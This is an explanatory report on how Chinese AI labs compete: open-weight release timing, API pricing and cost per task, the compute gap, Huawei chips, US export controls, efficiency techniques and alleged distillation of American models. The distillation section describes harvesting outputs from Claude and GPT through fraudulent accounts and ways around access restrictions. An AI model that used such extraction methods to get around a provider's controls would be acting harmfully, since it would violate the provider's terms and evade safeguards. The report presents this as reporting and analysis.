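Start-ups have mostly delayed releasing their weights rather than withheld them. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it launched the model, but Moonshot waited about ten days with K3 and twelve with K3.1 Pro. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai promised to release GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch. Outside hosts got GLM-5.4 nine days after Z.ai's subscribers, and 第一财经 reports that Z.ai delayed the model's API until it completed a safety evaluation. A delay of this length gives the developer a brief monopoly while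 interest is highest, but still lets other companies host the model afterwards.

Licences have conditions, though the best-known ones are mild. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a company to display the model's name if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Meta's Llama licence was stricter, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. A licence that made every host pay would be a much clearer sign that Chinese companies were moving away from giving their models away.

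Prices have risen more noticeably. In February, Z.ai charged $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for GLM-5, according to Artificial Analysis. It raised both prices by about 40% for GLM-5.1 and kept them there for GLM-5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). All three models have 40 billion active parameters, so the increase doesn't reflect a larger model. Z.ai did not raise prices again for GLM-5.4 (IT之家, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*, 2026).

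Moonshot's price increase was larger. In January, Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index at a quarter of the price. Luong gives their average prices as $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token. In October, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. Both average $4.00 by Luong's method. K3.1 Pro has nearly three times as many total parameters as the K2 models, which may explain part of the increase.

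Meanwhile, OpenAI was cutting its prices. In *Building abundant intelligence*, it announced an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. It then released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

### The price of a token and the cost of a task

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because some models use more tokens or need more attempts. The cost of a finished task is roughly:

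cost = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) / success rate

Cached input is text that the provider has processed before. An agent may call a model dozens of times during a task, and its software sends the whole history again with each call. The provider reuses its earlier calculations and charges less for the repeated part.

In long tasks, input can cost more than output. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* shows that the model processed 10.3 billion input tokens during the index tests and generated 135 million output tokens, a ratio of about 76 to 1. Even if every input token had come from the cache, input would have cost about $2,700 and output about $600. The price of cached input, which seldom appears in headlines, can therefore affect the total cost more than the output price does.

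The table gives the developers' prices for two pairs of models, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (spring 2026) | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (spring 2026) | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |
| GLM-5.4 (December 2026) | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had an uneven cost advantage over GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model. CAISI compared the two on seven benchmarks and found that V4 was cheaper on five, with its cost ranging from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because every other American model was either much weaker on public tests or much more expensive per token. It counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

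In the December figures, which 虎嗅网 attributes to Artificial Analysis, the American model GPT-6.2 Sol cost an average of $1.01 per task and scored 57, while GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 42. GLM-5.4 is cheaper for new input and output, but its cached input costs 2.6 times as much. That alone can't explain a fivefold difference, so GLM-5.4 must also have processed more tokens or had fewer of them cached. The averages include failed tasks, so the gap in cost per successful task is probably wider.

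Kimi K3.1 Pro is an even clearer case. Its list prices for input and output are the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but it cost almost three times as much per task on both versions 4.3 and 5 of the index. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that customers should judge a model by the cost of the whole task, since a strong model may get the answer right the first time. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but these results support it.

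CAISI's results and the December results involve different models, tests and definitions of cost, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the Chinese advantage shrank. The advantage was large in the summer. Willison describes a chart on which a July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.03 per task, while the higher-scoring models, American and Chinese, cost between $0.40 and $3. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis found that only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered the best score available at their cost, so for every Chinese model it had tested, an American model scored at least as well at the same cost or less.

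虎嗅网 concludes that China's price advantage has almost disappeared, which is fair for long, difficult tasks at high effort settings but too strong for simple ones. A 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer would cost about 0.6 cents on GLM-5.4 and 1.2 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers can also avoid Z.ai's price for cached input by using another provider, which only an open-weight model allows. Prime Intellect charges $0.10 for GLM-5.4's cached input, the same as OpenAI charges for Sol's.

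### The American response

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Google publishes its Gemma models. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Meta had moved from the open-weight Llama to closed Muse models, but by November Artificial Analysis was testing one called Muse Spark Open, which suggests that Meta has partly reversed course.

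None of these was near the American frontier. In late October, the two models with public weights that Artificial Analysis scored highest were both Chinese, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and they were 26 points behind the overall leader.

OpenAI and Google have paying customers for their best models and would lose revenue by giving them away. Nvidia has a stronger motive to publish its Nemotron models, because people who run them usually need Nvidia's chips. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Chan thinks American labs would be making a mistake by giving up on open weights, because developers around the world may settle on whichever models are easiest to adopt. Landay sees no reason the next leading open models couldn't be American.

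### What would make openness last or end

Whether Chinese labs keep releasing their models will probably depend most on the supply of chips. If they get enough chips to serve their own customers, outside companies that host their models will become competitors rather than helpers. It also depends on how their models compare with their rivals'. Anthropic has little to gain from the weights of a model weaker than its own, but a Chinese lab that took the lead would give its rivals something valuable by releasing its weights.

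Investors may also lose patience. Z.ai and MiniMax are now listed companies, and better models need more reinforcement learning, which their sales have to pay for. But competition within China discourages any one company from closing its models while the others stay open. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, developers who wanted them could switch to DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Governments could overrule the companies' calculations. Beijing could decide that the strongest models are too sensitive to publish, and some Americans want to restrict the use of Chinese weights. Chinese companies will most likely keep publishing good models but delay their best ones or keep them closed. Z.ai's next model will be an early test, since the company says it will be much larger than GLM-5.4 and more expensive to give away.

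## How do Chinese labs compete with far less computing power?

American companies have roughly six to nine times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Chinese labs make up part of the difference by renting chips abroad, designing models that do less calculation per token, and learning from research that others publish. They are still short of chips, and an American rule of November 2026 threatens their access to foreign data centres.

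### How large is the difference?

Analysts measure the total computing power of a mixed collection of chips as an equivalent number of one Nvidia model, usually the H100 from 2022 or the newer B300. A B300 does about two and a half times as many calculations per second as an H100 at the precision commonly used in training.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald estimates that this is enough to train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once. A single campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold the equivalent of more than 300,000 B300s.

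Estimates of all the chips China already has are rougher. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the known supply to reach about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a companion article, Nick Corvino finds that training and serving Chinese models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are busy at any time, which also gives 2.8 million. The second estimate depends heavily on the 20% assumption, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2026, so a Chinese stock of 2.8 million would equal about six weeks of those sales.

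Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity are closer together. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts American capacity at about seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, puts it at nine times. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, uses a figure of six to seven times, but counts all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Rented chips could explain much of the disagreement. If China owned a ninth as much capacity as the United States and renting added 60%, the ratio would fall from nine to 5.6.

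The gap in computing power between individual companies can be smaller than the gap between the two countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart.

Private investment is even more lopsided. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the website *US vs China*, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23.1 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference in total spending because it leaves out much of what governments and large companies pay for themselves. Alibaba and Tencent's combined capital spending was about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) in the second quarter of 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing at about $670 billion for the year. At their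 second-quarter rate, Alibaba and Tencent would spend about a tenth of that.

More money alone would not solve the problem. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by IFP, a Washington think tank.

### Four sources of chips

Grunewald's forecast divides China's new chips among three sources. It excludes a fourth source, chips rented abroad, because Chinese companies don't own them.

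| Source | Share of the 2026 forecast | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200s, imported legally | about 60% | about 190,000 |
| Huawei Ascend chips made in China | about 25% | about 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends that proxies had made illegally abroad | about 15% | about 50,000 |

The largest share is also among the least certain, because two governments must approve it. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has the computing speed of an H100 and more memory. Tang and Tran judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) that these sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of training chips in the short term. Beijing had not yet approved imports when Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* appeared. Chinese officials had told labs to run their models on Chinese chips and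 were considering H200s only for advanced research and development.

Chip smuggling is difficult to measure. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, give a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates tens of thousands for the same year, compared with about a million chips that Nvidia sold to China legally. By either estimate, smuggling supplemented a larger legal trade.

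Renting chips may now matter more than smuggling them. A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia, for example, on chips that never enter China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by over 60%. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer. Grunewald thought the two companies' biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, more than three quarters of what Grunewald expected all of China to acquire that year.

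### Huawei's memory bottleneck

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia sells 5.9 million chips. Each Ascend is also much weaker than an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of Nvidia's.

China's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. A model reads its active parameters from memory each time it generates a token. If those parameters take up 50 gigabytes, Nvidia's B300, which reads 8 terabytes a second, can go through them at most 160 times a second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, which limits it to 32 times. Each pass can serve many users, but slow memory still leaves the processor waiting for data.

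The processors themselves are easier to make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that millions of Ascend processor dies a month would take at most 20,000 silicon wafers, out of the 60,000 a month that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process on its advanced lines in 2026. Huawei can't turn all those dies into finished chips without enough memory. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for this year's chips comes from:

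| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not standard HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half use slower memory, so Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request. Slower memory matters less in that stage because the model processes the whole prompt at once and so does a lot of calculation for each byte it reads.

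Epoch AI's total is hard to reconcile with Grunewald's. Its 880,000 H100-equivalents are about 350,000 B300-equivalents, at two and a half H100s to a B300. That is more than four times what Grunewald expected from Huawei's Chinese production. An HBM shortage does not limit production of chips with the slower memory, which may explain part of the difference. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei and China gets what Grunewald forecast from the other sources, it will acquire nearly 600,000 B300-equivalents this year, the top of Grunewald's range.

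Chinese HBM production is growing quickly, but from a low base. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it also projects that Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

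Huawei compares better with Nvidia on other measures. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips so closely that they work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT offers, per dollar, as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's B300 but less than a third as much computing power.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the trend since 2022 as expansion "in fits and starts". The main steps were:

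| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia designed the H800, with slower links between chips, for China |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to the H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but faster memory |
| December 2024 | Restricted sales of HBM | Huawei relied on stockpiles and smuggling |
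| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Washington reversed course in July |
| December 2025 | Agreed to H200 sales | Deliveries also depended on Beijing |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence |

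The H20 shows why a single limit on chip speed works badly. The chip was too slow for efficient training but very good at running models for users, which depends heavily on memory. IFP warned in 2025 that three Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, enough to more than double China's existing H20 stock.

BIS (2026) announced the latest rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned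 buyers.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, each with the same TPP as an H100, which is almost three times the limit. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected places. That would be enough for many experiments and for answering users, but not for a large training run.

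Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or may face restrictions on future chip supplies. A week after the announcement, BIS blacklisted seven firms in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's own worst-case forecast, and BIS could still grant licences. Longer intervals would leave Moonshot further behind between releases even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If it were three months behind on the day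 of each release, it would be nine months behind just before the next one on a six-month schedule, and 15 months behind on a 12-month schedule.

### Doing less calculation per token

Chinese labs have put unusual effort into saving computation. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) lists sparse attention, linear attention and mixture-of-experts designs among their methods. DeepSeek has published detailed results for sparse attention, low-precision training and the reuse of earlier calculations.

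Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. In an ordinary attention layer, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. It computes a query q for the new token and has a key k and a value v for each earlier token. The layer's output is an average of the values, each weighted in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in q and in k. Processing the 128,000th token takes about 128,000 comparisons, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work.

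In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which uses a small "indexer" to give every earlier token a rough relevance score. The model then runs the full attention calculation on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The overall saving in computation is far less than 98%, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token, though with much simpler arithmetic, and the feed-forward layers require as much computation as before. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it released the model, and reported test scores about the same as its predecessor's.

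Low-precision training stores and multiplies numbers with fewer digits. Most developers had used 16 bits per number, while DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications with 8. An H800 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the numbers take up half the memory. The drawback is coarser rounding. The 8-bit format DeepSeek used can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of 0.125, so 1.30 becomes 1.25. Its range is also narrow, so if one number in a group is a million times larger than the others, scaling the group to fit turns the others into zeros.

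DeepSeek reduced the errors caused by low-precision training by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It also added up the results of multiplications at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training. DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of V3 at higher precision, so the full run was less than twice as fast as a 16-bit run would have been.

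Providers can charge less for cached input because they reuse keys and values they have already calculated. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when new text follows. Suppose an agent calls the model 20 times, starting with 50,000 tokens and adding 1,000 with each later call. Reuse cuts the input tokens the model processes from 1.19 million to 69,000, or 94% fewer.

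The stored keys and values take up a lot of memory, which is scarce in China. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, compresses them into a shorter list of numbers and needs 93% less space for them than DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model. That made it practical to keep them on ordinary disks. During one day in early 2025, DeepSeek already had the keys and values for 56% of its customers' input tokens in storage.

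American labs can use all of these methods too, because DeepSeek published them. A technique that halves the computation per token in both countries doesn't change the ratio of their computing power. An efficiency gain reduces a Chinese lab's disadvantage only while its American competitors lack something equally good, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they do. Even if Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold improvement from K2 to K3 had no American equivalent, it would only reduce America's sevenfold or ninefold advantage in computing power to about threefold.

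### Do the controls work?

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia could sell to China legally until October 2023, so V3 was a poor test of strict export controls. Even so, people who argue that the controls have failed usually start with DeepSeek. Many commentators argued in 2025 that its success showed that leading labs don't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to Congress that year, rejected that conclusion, partly because V3's published cost left out earlier experiments, but he saw some merit in the argument that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI.

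Controls may also have helped Huawei by guaranteeing it customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that the spread of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened, and that developers now adapt more models to these chips. Huawei's output rose from 200,000 chips in 2024 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026. But even before 2022, Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips, and it also pushes the change directly, for example by telling chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls. The controls also limit that growth by denying Huawei advanced tools and memory.

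There is more direct evidence that a chip shortage slows Chinese companies. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July, DeepSeek could not offer its larger V4 model to most customers in April, and MiniMax's founder blamed a lack of computing power for M4's limitations. Company leaders have an interest in blaming Washington for disappointing results, but it is hard to see why Moonshot would turn away paying customers if it had enough chips.

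The two sides disagree mainly about what China would do if it could buy more American chips. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, and others argue that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while tighter controls would speed up its move to self-reliance. Their opponents think China will build its own chip industry whatever the US does, so American chips would add to China's total chip supply.

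Rhodium Group projects the effects of both policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than China in each case.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
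|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in every column, but the result for 2030 depends heavily on China's own production. If Huang is right that strict controls would turn slow growth in Chinese production into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, although the lead in 2027 would be much larger under strict controls. If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls would make the 2030 lead 17-fold rather than fivefold with slow growth, or fivefold rather than threefold with fast growth.

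The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) strengthens the case for strict export controls for the next two years, because Huawei can't quickly make more chips to meet extra demand. After 2028, the case for selling American chips to China becomes stronger if Chinese HBM production grows as planned. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two, which would give Beijing a reason to pursue self-reliance without stopping Chinese companies from getting American chips.

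### Could more chips mean faster research?

A lead in computing power would matter more if AI systems did most AI research. A lab could then use some chips to run more copies of its best model as researchers and others to run their experiments. Better models would do better research, which would produce still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in chips before this happens. Huang plays down the idea and expects ordinary progress.

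Parrack estimates that if two labs have equally capable models and one has 3.5 times as much computing power, it might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the difference in chips because research is hard to divide up. Many experiments can't start until others finish, and extra researchers increasingly repeat one another's work. Parrack's figures are close to a square-root rule:

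research speed ∝ √(computing power)

By that rule, a country with nine times as much computing power would do research three times as fast if it could pool all its chips in one project. Pooling could also help China. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power, divided equally among five companies, and China has one unit in a single national project. Each American company would have 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project and, by the same rule, would work only about 1.3 times as fast.

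The record so far shows no sign that American labs have been progressing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs. At that rate, the Chinese labs would have fallen almost six months further behind every year, but the measured lag was shorter in 2026 than its average from 2023 to 2025. However, Chinese labs have the easier task of following, since they can use published methods and train on the outputs of American models. The public record also leaves out unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, where faster research would appear first.

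Rhodium Group notes that labs have used AI for years to write code and make better use of chips, but that models can't yet build their successors without people. As long as people choose the experiments and judge the results, adding chips speeds up only part of the work. Parrack calls the analysis preliminary, and the 1.9 is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

A large stock of chips would be valuable even if research did not speed up, because the same chips can run finished models. Parrack points out that with models of equal ability, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China devoted half its computing power to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units to 0.5, where China's total is 1 unit).

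## How much do Chinese models owe to the outputs of American ones?

Chinese labs have almost certainly trained some of their models on answers from Claude and GPT, a method called distillation. American companies and officials say the labs did this on a huge scale. Distillation probably sped up the labs' work on programming and agents, but how much is unclear because no public evidence separates its effect from that of their own research.

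### Three ways to learn from another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token i a probability of pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the error is:

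error = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% chance of coming next and "Sydney" 6%. A written answer contains only one of the two words, but a student trained on the probabilities also learns how plausible the other one was. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on the probabilities doesn't work through a paid service, which doesn't reveal them. A customer could estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but measuring that 6% to within about a percentage point would take more than 500 requests for a single token.

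The second method is to collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them. This works through any service that shows text. The most useful text is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which American companies now hide or summarise. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic test in which a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by about nine points. Measuring the whole benefit of distillation would also require the student's score without any Claude data.

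The third method uses the teacher as a judge. The student attempts a task, the teacher marks the attempt against a list of criteria, and the mark becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. This also works through a text-only service. A mark contains much less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own work, including its mistakes.

### The accusations and the replies

Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security.

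Anthropic published the first large numbers that same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

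In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot specifically of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. When the US threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026)).

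Data from Fable 5 could explain only part of K3's quality. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot launched K3, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. Anthropic's evidence on this point is also thin. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, in which Z.ai tried to distill Fable but gave up. Moonshot could still have learned a great deal from older Claude models.

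On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies list 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that Beijing directed them.

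None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but the models' release dates weaken this argument. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly used, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. These three came out after DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so they could have helped only later versions. The GPT-4 variants on the list are old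 enough to have contributed to V3 and R1.

### How much data did the labs collect?

The table gives Anthropic's counts from February and September. The last column divides each September count by the length of its period.

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million |
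| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. That is a lot for post-training, since the main set of example answers for Olmo 3, the open American model, had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs, and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

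The September counts weaken that judgement because they total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. By Lambert's method, Alibaba alone would have handled 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Not all of that would be useful training data, because the estimate covers whole exchanges and a lab discards poor or repetitive answers.

Some exchanges also had other purposes. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and used at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If the allegations are true, an evaluator who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service could have received some of Claude's answers, which is a reason to prefer tests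 on downloaded weights.

Outsiders can't check any of these counts, because Anthropic has not published its logs. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, so it benefits if people believe Chinese progress depends on American models. But the accusations are detailed, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. It is much more likely that the counts are somewhat wrong than that the campaigns didn't happen.

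### Do test results reveal the effect?

If distillation drove the catch-up, Chinese progress should have accelerated once the campaigns began. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025. The result held after adjusting for how much harder gains are near the top of the scale.

The timing fits Moonshot, since the American agencies date its campaign from mid-2025. It fits Z.ai less well, because the agencies accuse it of using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May 2026, long after the acceleration began. The Epoch index also provides contrary evidence, since the American lead on it grew in the second half of 2025. scaling01 does not consider the method good and offers several other explanations, including selection, since the two Chinese labs with the fastest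 growth may simply be the ones whose risks succeeded.

Another explanation is that following is easier than leading. OpenAI had to discover that reasoning models were worth building, whereas DeepSeek knew this from o1 before releasing R1. A follower can skip many failed experiments without seeing any of the leader's training examples.

Labs can also train for well-known benchmarks, which may be why open-weight models are further behind on private tests than on public ones. Distillation could produce the same pattern, because a lab can ask Claude to solve thousands of tasks like the public ones. The difference between public and private results is therefore not enough to distinguish distillation from benchmark training.

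Chinese labs have also published advances of their own, such as R1's training method and sparse attention. Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation does "not fully explain" their progress and can improve a model only to a limited extent (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). The semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke makes a similar case, crediting Chinese labs with greatly reducing the computation that attention requires (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). These explanations are compatible with distillation, because more efficient attention lets a lab do more training with its chips and distillation gives it better examples to train on.

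Reinforcement learning limits what distillation can do, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. A lab can pay to use Claude to grade them, but it must generate them on its own chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 through post-training with a large amount of reinforcement learning, so answers collected from American models are unlikely to explain the improvement on their own.

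### Why a student may match its teacher only in places

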